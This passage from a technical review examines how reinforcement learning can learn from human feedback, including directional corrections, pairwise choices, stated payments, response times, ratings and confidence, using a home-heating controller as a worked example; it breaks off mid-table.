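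### Asking which way to change

An occupant who says "a bit warmer" is giving directional feedback. It tells the controller how to improve its action, but the occupant doesn't have to work out the right setting. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a model φ to predict these directions from the state s and the action a. The model then corrects the controller's proposed action step by step:

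aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

Suppose the controller proposes 18°C, and the model predicts a change of +1 at 18°C, +1 at 19°C, +0.5 at 20°C and 0 at 20.5°C. The corrected setting is 20.5°C. The corrections stop when they become very small or after a set number of steps. The designer chooses the basic step size, because "warmer" doesn't specify how much.

Schiavi and colleagues used the model to guide a controller's exploration in every second training episode, while the controller still learned from the task's own reward. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 directional labels reduced the training needed by about a third. It took five times as many good-or-bad labels to match that improvement. When a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything, 350 to 500 directional labels were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels.

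Part of the gap probably arises because random actions are rarely right. In billiards, the simulated teacher called a shot "good" only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. If there is one correct direction, a random shot has a 1 in 36 chance of being good, so almost every label is "bad" and the average label carries about 0.18 bits. A label of "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" carries about one bit, even when the shot is far off.

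A program gave the labels in these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in less than 40 minutes, or just under five seconds each. Each label was "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "already right". The controller trained with these labels then steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

Directional labels can also convey a preference that the task's reward leaves out. The original simulated robot passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 labels favouring one side, it chose that side 96% of the time, and its success rate rose from 80% to 83%.

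The method works best for small corrections. In an unfamiliar building, where the robot needed to change direction sharply, it succeeded 68% of the time without feedback, 65% with corrections of up to 60 degrees, and 61% with corrections of up to 180 degrees, while collisions rose from 4% to 21%. Directional feedback also leaves the reason for a request unclear. An occupant who asks for "cooler" may be too hot or worried about the bill, so the label doesn't help the controller decide what to do when energy becomes cheaper.

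### What a designer gives up

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to compare these options. Its nine dimensions describe the form of feedback, such as whether it evaluates or instructs, whether the person volunteers it, and whether it concerns one moment or a whole episode. It also lists seven qualities that good feedback should have:

- expressiveness, or how well people can convey what they mean
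- ease of giving it
- definiteness, or how clearly the system can record the feedback and its uncertainty
- independence from context
- precision, or consistency when someone judges the same thing again
- freedom from bias
- informativeness for the model

Improving one quality of feedback often weakens another. Letting an occupant speak freely makes feedback more expressive, but its meaning then depends more on the person and the situation. Offering fewer possible answers should make people more consistent, though each answer can then carry less information. Demonstrations convey a lot but take effort, and because a task can be done in many ways, people may not demonstrate it the same way twice. Combining several sources can correct the bias of any one of them, but the sources may disagree, and the system then needs more feedback to average out the differences. The framework draws on a survey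 of 141 papers, but many of these trade-offs are inferred by reasoning rather than measured.

Separate scores require more answers from the user. Rating comfort, noise and savings takes three answers per evening, and adding a confidence score to each makes six. The answers may also overlap, because someone who enjoyed an evening may give it high marks for everything. If a person's comfort and noise scores have a correlation of 0.9, a straight-line prediction from one accounts for 81% of the variation in the other, and some of the remaining 19% will be random error. None of the experiments with MAVRL, CueLearner or the general preference model measured how strongly people's scores for different aspects are correlated.

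Someone also has to choose the weights, or the system can learn them from a few overall comparisons in which neither option is better on every aspect. Suppose one evening scores 8 for comfort and 4 for savings, and another scores 5 and 8. If the occupant prefers the first, comfort must have a weight above 57% in a weighted sum. Comparing an evening that scores 8 on both aspects with one that scores 4 on both would not help determine the weights, because the first is better on both.

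When several people have a stake in the result, the answers to these questions also depend on who gives them. In a flat where the landlord pays for the heating, the occupant has little reason to give savings any weight, while the landlord may care about little else. Separate scores can record both interests, but the occupant and landlord still have to agree on how much weight to give savings.

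## Can choices alone show how strong a preference is?

An occupant who picks a warm evening over a cool one 19 times out of 20 seems to care more about warmth than one who picks it 12 times out of 20. Supporters of comparisons infer the strength of a preference from this consistency. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two records into gaps in return of 2.94 and 0.41, so the occupants don't have to rate how much they care.

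Critics reply that consistency shows how easily people can tell which option is better, and that the difference may be easy to see but trivial. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would pick the better answer almost every time in both pairs, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important.

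Most real datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't record how consistently people choose. A reward model has to pool answers about similar pairs instead. Skalse and colleagues stress that even with unlimited repetition, choices reveal how strong a preference is only if people's errors follow the assumed pattern.

### A proof with two occupants

Whitfill and Slocum go further and prove that no algorithm that learns only from choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the chatbot its developer would prefer. The proof also works for heating programs:

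1. Two programs differ in only two situations. Program N is better on frosty nights, and program D is better on mild afternoons.
2. Anna cares mostly about the nights, so she prefers N overall. Ben works from home and cares mostly about the afternoons, so he prefers D.
3. When the system asks about frosty nights, both of them pick N. When it asks about mild afternoons, both pick D. Their answers are identical.
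4. An algorithm that gets identical answers must recommend the same program to both, and that program is wrong for either Anna or Ben.

Asking the same questions again doesn't help, because Anna and Ben will keep giving the same answers. The conclusion applies to every method that uses only these choices, including those that first turn them into a numerical reward.

In practice, training improves the fit to some comparisons at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons while they trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons was higher at the end than at the start. The data contained no information about which comparisons were less important to get right.

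The proof leaves out noise by assuming that Anna and Ben never waver. A supporter of the Bradley-Terry model could reply that real people waver, and that Anna would waver more about the afternoons because she cares less about them. The spelling example answers this objection with an argument about how people behave, which is separate from the proof.

### Choices that trade one situation for another

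One more question would tell Anna and Ben apart: "Would you rather have a whole day with program N or with program D?" The answer is still a plain choice, without a score or a slider. The theorem excludes this question by allowing only comparisons within a single situation.

Choices between whole segments can even show how much more one problem matters than another. Suppose an occupant would choose four stuffy half-hours over one freezing half-hour, but would choose the freezing one over six stuffy ones. If the penalties for each half-hour add up, as they do in a return without discounting, a freezing half-hour is between four and six times as bad as a stuffy one.

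How much choices can show about the strength of a preference depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, error-free comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward up to its overall scale. In others, the comparisons are consistent with many rewards that share the same order and zero point but have different gaps between values.

Choices between gambles are more informative. Suppose an occupant can have either a modest evening for certain or a gamble between a perfect evening, valued at 1, and a freezing one, valued at 0. If the occupant finds the two options equally good when the gamble has an 80% chance of a perfect evening, the modest evening is worth 0.8. Five well-chosen questions narrow this value to a range of about 0.03 if the occupant makes no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over all such gambles determine the returns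 of complete behaviours, except for their scale and zero point. This relies on people weighing each outcome by its probability, but Kahneman and Tversky found that people often give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

For a controller, the theorem matters most when each comparison covers only one kind of situation. If the occupant compares one frosty hour with another, and one mild hour with another, the answers can't show how to weigh frosty hours against mild ones. Comparing whole days can, if the days contain both. Weighing winter against summer would take even longer segments, or summaries of them. The one-to-two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used are convenient to judge but leave little room for such trade-offs.

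The strength of a preference matters even more when outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues point out that knowing how someone ranks behaviours isn't enough to find the best controller in an environment with chance events. Similarly, we couldn't decide whether to risk frozen pipes just from a ranking of single nights.

A designer can also include energy cost in the comparison. If the occupant chooses Monday's heating over Tuesday's when it costs €1 more, but not when it costs €2 more, the difference in comfort is worth between €1 and €2 to them. This puts comfort on the same scale as energy cost, which comparisons of comfort alone cannot do.

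### Asking what an improvement is worth

Some researchers train models without information about preference strength. *GOPO* (2026) describes a way to train language models using only the ranks of the rewards, because a reward model that learned from comparisons may get their sizes wrong. This keeps meaningless differences in reward size from affecting training, but it also discards meaningful ones. The best of several answers gets the same rank whether it prevents a medical error or only reads a little better than the others.

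Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people for the strength directly, in money. Annotators see two answers, put the better one on top and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The reward model then learns to reduce

L = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the amount. If an occupant would pay €6 to avoid a freezing evening and 20 cents to avoid a stuffy one, the model learns gaps of 6 and 0.2. One freezing evening then counts as much as 30 stuffy ones.

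Units of money are evenly spaced, while the points on a scale from 1 to 5 may not be. But the method still assumes that each extra euro matters as much to the person as the last. Some people also name larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. This keeps people who name large amounts from dominating the data, but it also removes any real difference between people in how much they care.

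Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 of these judgements from five annotators. Some of the judgements use a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. Nobody paid, so the amounts are only what the annotators said they would pay. The annotators reported informally that each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of examples that several of them judged.

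The clearest test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which chatbot was better overall. The annotators first chose between the answers to each prompt and gave a payment amount for each choice. The algorithm then had to learn only the proportion in which to mix the two chatbots. With choices alone, it in effect favours the chatbot that wins on more prompts, whereas with payments it favours the one with the higher total.

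Payments identified the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases and choices in 83.3%, so counting wins was usually enough. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments were right 44 times and choices 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either pick counted as right when an annotator liked both chatbots equally.

Two details may make this result look stronger than it is. An annotator who had just put a high price on one answer may have felt obliged to prefer the chatbot that gave it. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

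The overall preference in this test was itself a plain choice, covering three prompts at once. The experiment therefore shows that payments can predict such a choice. It also shows that people can make the choice when there are only a few prompts, but nobody could compare two chatbots on thousands of prompts this way.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model that is now old, on the payments and on the choices alone:

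| Measure | Choices | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that annotators preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as another AI model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

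Payments seem to have shifted the model's emphasis from style to substance without making it right more often. This is what the method should do, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing would score 50% on the first row, and the table has no margins of error. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far the model may move from its original version. With one value, the first-row scores were 50% for choices and 65% for payments, but with another, both were 34%.

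Training on payments also cut the error in predicting further payments by 56%, but the comparison was with a system that had not been trained on any. The result shows that a model can learn a pattern in people's payments, but not that a chatbot or controller would behave better.

Whitfill and Slocum also criticize the Bradley-Terry model because the payments don't follow a logistic curve. This objection is weak. The model's logistic curve describes the noise in repeated judgments of the same pair, and it doesn't restrict how strengths vary from one pair to another.

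In a simulation, a program reported the exact gap in reward for each pair, which is much more exact than real annotators are. Training on these gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward than training on choices, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than training on choices did after 14,000.

### How response time reveals strength

The time people take to choose may also reveal how strong their preference is, without an extra question. They tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide.

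The evidence starts at zero. It moves up when it favours option A and down when it favours option B. Its average speed equals the utility gap v, which is how much more the person values A than B, but random noise also pushes it up and down. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

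mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When v is 0, the mean time is a². Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that without the times, this is the logistic model that economists already use for choices. With barriers at plus and minus one half, the first formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The model then predicts:

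| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

The times are in the model's own units, not seconds. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the choices change a lot and the time falls by only 8%. The time halves between gaps of 4 and 8, while the choices barely change. To tell a gap of 8 from a gap of 4 using choices alone, someone would have to notice that the person picks the worse option once in about 3,000 answers instead of once in 56.

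Choice and time together recover the gap, for a simple reason. At the moment of decision, the evidence is at either +a or −a. If the person picks A with probability P, its average over many decisions is aP − a(1 − P), or a(2P − 1). The noise averages out to zero, so this must also equal the average speed multiplied by the mean time. Therefore

v = a(2P − 1) / mean time

This gives 0.5 × 0.964 / 0.1205 = 4 for the fourth row of the table and 0.5 × 0.9993 / 0.0625 = 8 for the last row.

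Response time can also distinguish strong preferences from careful judgement. Suppose a cautious occupant has a gap of 2 and barriers at ±1, and a hasty one has a gap of 4 and barriers at ±0.5. Both pick the better evening 98.2% of the time, because choices depend only on the gap multiplied by the barrier height. But the cautious occupant takes 0.48 units of time on average, and the hasty one takes 0.12. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can identify the barrier and the scale of the preferences when choices cannot.

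The model still sets the size of the noise to 1 by convention. If one person had twice the gap, barrier and noise of another, both would make the same choices at the same speed. Response times are therefore safer for comparing two preferences of one person than the preferences of two people.

The drift-diffusion model is itself an assumption, but a weaker one may be enough, namely that people answer faster when they feel a larger difference between the options. Using this assumption, *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can replace the assumptions about the shape of the noise that choices alone would require.

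### When a small majority cares less

Response times can also matter when a system pools answers from many people. Suppose seven in ten residents of a shared house slightly prefer a cool lounge, with a gap of 1, and the other three strongly prefer a warm one, with a gap of 6. With barriers at ±0.5, about 51% of the votes will be for cool, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would put cool slightly ahead. But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1, which clearly favors warm. The response times hint at this, because votes for warm would take 0.14 units on average and votes for cool 0.23.

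Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't work here because people have different gaps. Echenique and colleagues instead give each vote a weight that depends on how long it took, then average the weighted votes. They prove that this average converges on the true average gap even if each person votes only once and stays anonymous. The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. If the residents who like it cool are more cautious, they will take longer to vote, and the method will underestimate how strongly they prefer it.

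### Learning from one answer per pair

The formula for v needs an average time for each pair, but most datasets have only one answer per pair. Dividing that answer by its own time would be far too noisy. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, first train a model to predict the mean time t for any pair and make a rough estimate r₁ of the gap. With barriers at ±1, they then train the final estimate r by reducing

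L = (Y − (T − t)r₁ − rt)²

where Y is +1 or −1 for the choice and T is the recorded time. The middle term largely cancels errors in the first two estimates. Suppose the predicted time is 10% too long and the rough gap is 20% too large. Without the middle term, the final gap would be about 9% too small. With it, the final gap is about 2% too large.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. A likely reason, based on the table above, is that each increase of 4 in the gap makes informative mistakes about 55 times rarer, while doubling a large gap only halves the decision time. The guarantee holds if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

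*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It requires only that, within a group such as one annotator's answers, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and places an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of 0 last. The reward model then learns gaps that make this ranking likely.

Suppose an occupant takes one second to pick Monday over Tuesday and three seconds to pick Wednesday over Thursday. If the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of the observed ranking is

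e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.49

If the model predicts a gap of 1 for the faster choice and 2 for the slower one, the probability falls to 0.22, so training favours the larger gap for the faster choice. The Bradley-Terry model would score this prediction and its reverse equally. With only one comparison in a group, the two methods are the same.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, adapt to a new person. The network sees a few of the person's comparisons and predicts the next one without retraining. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer that sees only choices can keep making errors about a new person, however many examples it gets. This limit is specific to that network, since they assume Bradley-Terry choices,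 from which ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's preferences. Giving the network the ratio of average choice to average response time removes the lasting error, because that ratio is proportional to the gap in value between the two options. The averages have to come from several people who share the same preferences.

### Simulated clocks and real ones

Most of the encouraging results come from programs that generate response times from a known gap:

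| Study | Source of the times | Result with times, compared with choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Lower error, including on a dataset of AI-generated images |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated from models of real participants | Fewer errors in finding the best option |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated | Same accuracy with 61 to 83% of the data |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Real, 227 annotators | Poor |
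| Sun and colleagues | Simulated | 87.5% accuracy on unfamiliar preferences, against 69.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Real, 42 participants | 70.5% accuracy on unfamiliar people, against 63.1% |
| Echenique and colleagues | Real, 98 participants | 0.998 similarity to the target, against 0.993 to 0.994 |

The second row refers to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three real datasets, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak, as the model predicts. Because the answers were simulated, this tests the algorithm rather than people.

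The participants in Sun and colleagues' real dataset chose between pairs of snacks, knowing they would get one snack at random from the chosen pair. The advantage of using times grew from 2.4 percentage points with four examples to 7.4 with sixteen. Besides the choices and times, the network received each participant's ratings of the snacks.

Echenique and colleagues used choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Their measure covers only how much weight people gave the amount relative to the delay, so it doesn't test whether response times recover the overall strength of a preference. Both methods were already close to the target, which the researchers had calculated from choices alone.

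Kaufmann and colleagues took their real data from MultiPref, the language-model dataset on which Cao, Xu and colleagues tested RE-PO. Its annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several aspects and justify their answers, and the recorded time included these tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra time hid any link between how quickly annotators chose and how strong their preferences were.

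On the same data, ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better. It raised the reward model's score by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test described earlier. Ranking by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. So the most useful sign of strength in this dataset was the consistency of choices, measured across people instead of within one person. This supports the view that choices alone can show how strong a preference is, although the method needs four answers per pair, and people may also agree unanimously about something trivial.

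Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the method on controllers for three simulated walking and swimming robots and a car merging onto a motorway. They used the true difference in return as the strength signal instead of response time. The controllers generally improved, but the gains were often within the margin of error.

### Slow readers and careless clickers

A recorded time includes reading or watching the options as well as deciding, so a long text can delay even an easy choice. Suppose one unit of the model's time is ten seconds, and gaps of 4 and 8 lead to average decision times of 1.2 and 0.6 seconds. If both options together take one second to read, the recorded times are 2.2 and 1.6 seconds. The formula then gives gaps of 2.2 and 3.1, so the second preference no longer looks twice as strong as the first.

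A constant delay may do little harm if the system only has to find the best option. Li and colleagues got similar results in their simulations with and without subtracting it. A delay that varies from pair to pair is worse, because the system could mistake a longer delay for a weaker preference. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping texts of similar complexity before comparing response times, although grouping by length didn't make the response times in MultiPref useful.

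Attention is harder to correct for. Someone who stops to answer the door looks undecided. Clicking through the questions without reading looks like certainty, so ResponseRank would rank those careless choices as the person's strongest preferences. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' focus can vary, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. That would remove much of the convenience of response times, which otherwise cost nothing to record.

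In the flat, the occupant has already experienced both evenings and may have decided between them before the question appears, so the response time could mostly measure how long they took to find their phone. Response times are better suited to choices people make on the spot, such as between two short clips of a robot.

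## Are people's scores and stated confidence reliable enough to use?

Asking an occupant to score a cold evening is a more direct way to learn how much they minded it than measuring their response time. But the score only helps if they would give a similar evening a similar score. Researchers can check this by asking people the same questions twice without telling them about the repeats.

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 online workers to judge a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Half the workers judged every clip "good" or "bad", and the other half gave it a whole number from 0 to 10. The last hundred clips were the same as the first hundred. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

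The table shows how closely the workers' answers matched their own earlier ones, and how closely random answers would have matched them. The last column shows where the workers' agreement falls between chance and perfect agreement.

| Answer | Agreement | Random answers | Progress from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
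| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

If scores within two points of each other count as a match, they look at least as consistent as verdicts. But a first score of 7 then matches any second score from 5 to 9, so the scale separates only two or three levels of quality.

The comparison with chance is also rough, because it assumes people use every answer equally often. Someone who presses "good" at random for 80% of clips will agree with themselves 68% of the time, and someone who only gives scores of 7, 8 or 9 will always be within two points.

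However, the 76.3% self-agreement rate understates the reliability of single verdicts, because an error in either session can cause a mismatch. If all the clips were equally hard, a worker who gave their usual verdict 86% of the time would match themselves on only 76% of clips (0.86² + 0.14²).

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between 76.3% and 77.7%, or in how closely the two kinds of feedback followed the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping try to learn. These results don't prove that scores and verdicts are equally good. With 45 people in each group, a typical test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so it will often miss a smaller one. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide how small a difference would be negligible and then rule out anything larger.

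### Changing standards and personal scales

Between sessions, 48 of the 90 workers became more generous and 26 became stricter. For each of these 74 workers, the average score changed by more than half a point on the scale, or the share of "good" verdicts changed by more than five percentage points.

Chance explains some of this. If a worker changed 24 of 100 verdicts in random directions, the share of "good" verdicts would move by more than five points about three times in ten. But it moved that far for 33 of the 45 workers who gave verdicts, far more than chance would explain.

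A statistical test for each worker found a significant change in 15 of those who gave verdicts and 27 of those who gave scores. Scores may be less stable, but they also reveal changes in a person's standard too small to turn a "good" into a "bad".

Workers also rated the same clips differently. The average worker's scores had a significantly different pattern from those of 84% of the others who gave scores. Among workers who gave verdicts, the figure was 58%. A heating controller that pooled raw scores from two occupants could therefore treat one person's 6 as worse than the other's 8, even if both meant "comfortable".

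### Turning personal scores into labels

Yu and colleagues' remedy is STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), a filter that sits between the person and the learning algorithm:

1. It splits the person's first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. When a new score arrives, the filter tries it in each group and measures how far apart the groups are. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the scores in one group would have to move to match the other.
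3. It keeps the score in whichever group leaves the two further apart, and labels it positive or negative accordingly.
4. It computes a "confidence degree" from the score's position within its group. A score beyond the group's average, on the side away from the other group, gets a weight above 1. A score on the near side gets a weight below 1.
5. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the filter usually swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one to reduce the overlap.

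Suppose a strict occupant's positive scores are 7, 8 and 9 and their negative scores are 2, 3 and 4. A new score of 6 goes in whichever group leaves the two groups' averages further apart. The averages are 4.5 points apart if the 6 joins the positive group and 4.25 if it joins the negative group, so it counts as positive. For a generous occupant with positive scores of 8, 9 and 10 and negative scores of 5, 6 and 7, the distances are 2.25 and 3, so the same 6 counts as negative.

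The weights are harder to justify. Suppose the positive scores follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores are much lower. By the paper's formulas, a 9 gets a weight of 1.84, a 7 gets 0.84 and a 6 gets 0.98. The 6 should be more doubtful than the 7 because it is closer to the negative scores, yet it gets more weight. The confidence degree is also inferred rather than stated by the person giving the score.

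The researchers multiplied each label by its weight and used the results to train a separate TAMER controller for each worker. They then ran every controller ten times on the real robot, where returns could range from −50 to 14. Controllers trained on filtered scores had an average return 4.22 higher than those trained on verdicts and 5.12 higher than those trained on raw scores. The researchers had subtracted 5 from the raw scores to allow negative values.

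Raw scores therefore did no better than verdicts, and their extra detail helped only after filtering. Two simpler filters gave lower returns than STEADY, by 4.99 when scores were split at 5 and by 6.07 when they were split at the average of recent scores. Both filters discard the size of the score, but the study didn't test STEADY without weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

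These results come from one easy task that took each worker about half an hour. The workers judged recordings, so they couldn't adapt their feedback to the controller they were training. An occupant's standards could change much more over a winter.

### When "80% sure" means 80%

If a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether people who say they are "80% sure" are right about 80% of the time. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments that found little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but pronounced overconfidence when people had to give a range for an unknown number. Moore and Healy report that ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time contain it less than half the time.

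Much of this overconfidence comes from how the question is asked. The experiments in *Subjective probability intervals* almost eliminated it by giving people the ranges and asking how likely each was to contain the answer. A controller's designer therefore has good reason to ask "How sure are you that Monday was better?" rather than ask for a range, such as the least and most that a warmer evening might be worth.

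Correcting a person's stated confidence is difficult. Klayman and colleagues found stable differences between individuals, so a correction could remain useful for the same person. But overconfidence also varied with the subject of the questions, so a correction based on questions about room temperatures might not work for robot movements. Estimating a correction also takes many answers, because a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of 20 answers could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right.

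### Doubt about blurred digits

Collecting several people's doubts about an example can correct a wrong label and can show a model which examples are ambiguous. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated these effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and images from a program that blends two digits into one.

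The researchers recruited 480 annotators, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people answered for each image. To make a soft label, the researchers counted "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1, and averaged them across people. Someone who said "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 would contribute 67% for 4 and 33% for 9.

The researchers trained three small neural networks on the original labels, then on the annotators' majority labels, and then on the soft labels. The gain from the original to the majority labels measures the effect of correcting labels, and any further gain with soft labels measures the effect of recording doubt. The table shows the range of these gains across the three networks, in percentage points of accuracy.

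| Images | Corrected labels | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the program's labels mattered most for blended images that everyone read the same way, because those labels were often wrong by human standards. Recording doubt helped in every group, though the gains on handwritten digits were often small compared with the variation between runs.

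Soft labels improved the networks' probabilities more than their accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the gap between each network's probabilities and the annotators' soft labels, where zero is a perfect match. On disputed handwritten digits, the gap for their best network was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on soft labels. This test somewhat favours training on soft labels, since it compares the networks' output with the same kind of label.

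The results also don't show how much people's statements of doubt contributed. The soft labels combine those statements with disagreement between people, and the researchers did not test a version that ignored "unsure". Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" made little difference. Votes from six people may therefore have provided most of the benefit even without the "unsure" option.

Disagreement between people is less useful for a controller that serves one person. Annotators labelling a blurred digit are all trying to read the same mark, so their average is a sensible target, but residents who disagree about whether a lounge is too warm may want different temperatures.

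### Confidence in a matter of taste

A preference has no independently correct answer, so an occupant's "80% sure" can only be checked against what they say when asked again or what they later choose. Repeated answers will agree less often than the stated confidence suggests, even when that confidence is accurate. Someone who would pick Monday on 80% of occasions gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time.

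Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, asked 123 people to score how much they liked 108 sweet snacks and how certain they were of each score. Later in the same session, people scored everything again. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.862 for liking but only 0.472 for certainty, so people were much more consistent about what they liked than about how sure they were.

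These correlations give a rough idea of how much usable information a score contains. If the scores follow a bell curve and the errors are random, a repeat correlation of r corresponds to ½ log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits. That is 1.4 bits for liking and 0.5 for certainty, far less than the 3.3 bits a ten-point scale could carry in theory. Simpler feedback also contains errors, and a good-or-bad verdict that matches the person's usual view 86% of the time carries at most about 0.4 bits. The comparison favours scores despite their noise, but it is only suggestive because snacks and robot clips are different tasks.

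Liking scores predicted later choices less well. For people who chose after their first round of scoring, the scores predicted their choices with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This figure was lower because the researchers had deliberately made at least half of the choices close.

Choosing also changed the scores. Snacks that people chose gained 5.0 points relative to the ones they rejected. In a comparison group that scored everything twice before choosing, the chosen snacks gained 2.6 points, because random errors in the first scores can produce this pattern on their own. The remaining 2.4 points suggest that making a choice changes what people like, or at least what they report liking. If a system asks for both comparisons and scores, asking for one may change people's answers to the other.

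Stated certainty gives some information about how repeatable a score is. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, had students score 200 snacks three times. Scores varied less when students felt more certain, but the typical correlation between certainty and variation was only −0.245. Certainty also tended to rise with each round, so the same stated certainty could mean something different by the last one.

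Evidence from choices is mixed on whether confidence predicts consistency. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, people's choices agreed more with their earlier ratings when they had felt confident about both items. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* reports no significant link between certainty and consistency when people chose among three options.

A weak link between confidence and reliability would justify giving confident answers somewhat more weight, but it is a poor basis for the huge gap in influence between "very sure" and "very unsure" answers in the vibration study. That study also had no comparison group without confidence scores.

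Repeatability is an imperfect test of confidence because feeling sure can make people stick to an answer. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports an experiment that raised people's confidence in a perceptual task without making them more accurate. Those whose confidence rose most also became the most reluctant to change their minds. An occupant who confidently repeats "Monday" could be remembering the earlier answer rather than comparing the two evenings again.

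### Answers without a preference behind them

All the methods so far assume that people have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot.

In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were on the same scale. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

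For PRISM, they then looked closely at 44 pairs in which a person had given different scores to exactly the same reply. They sorted these by the likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
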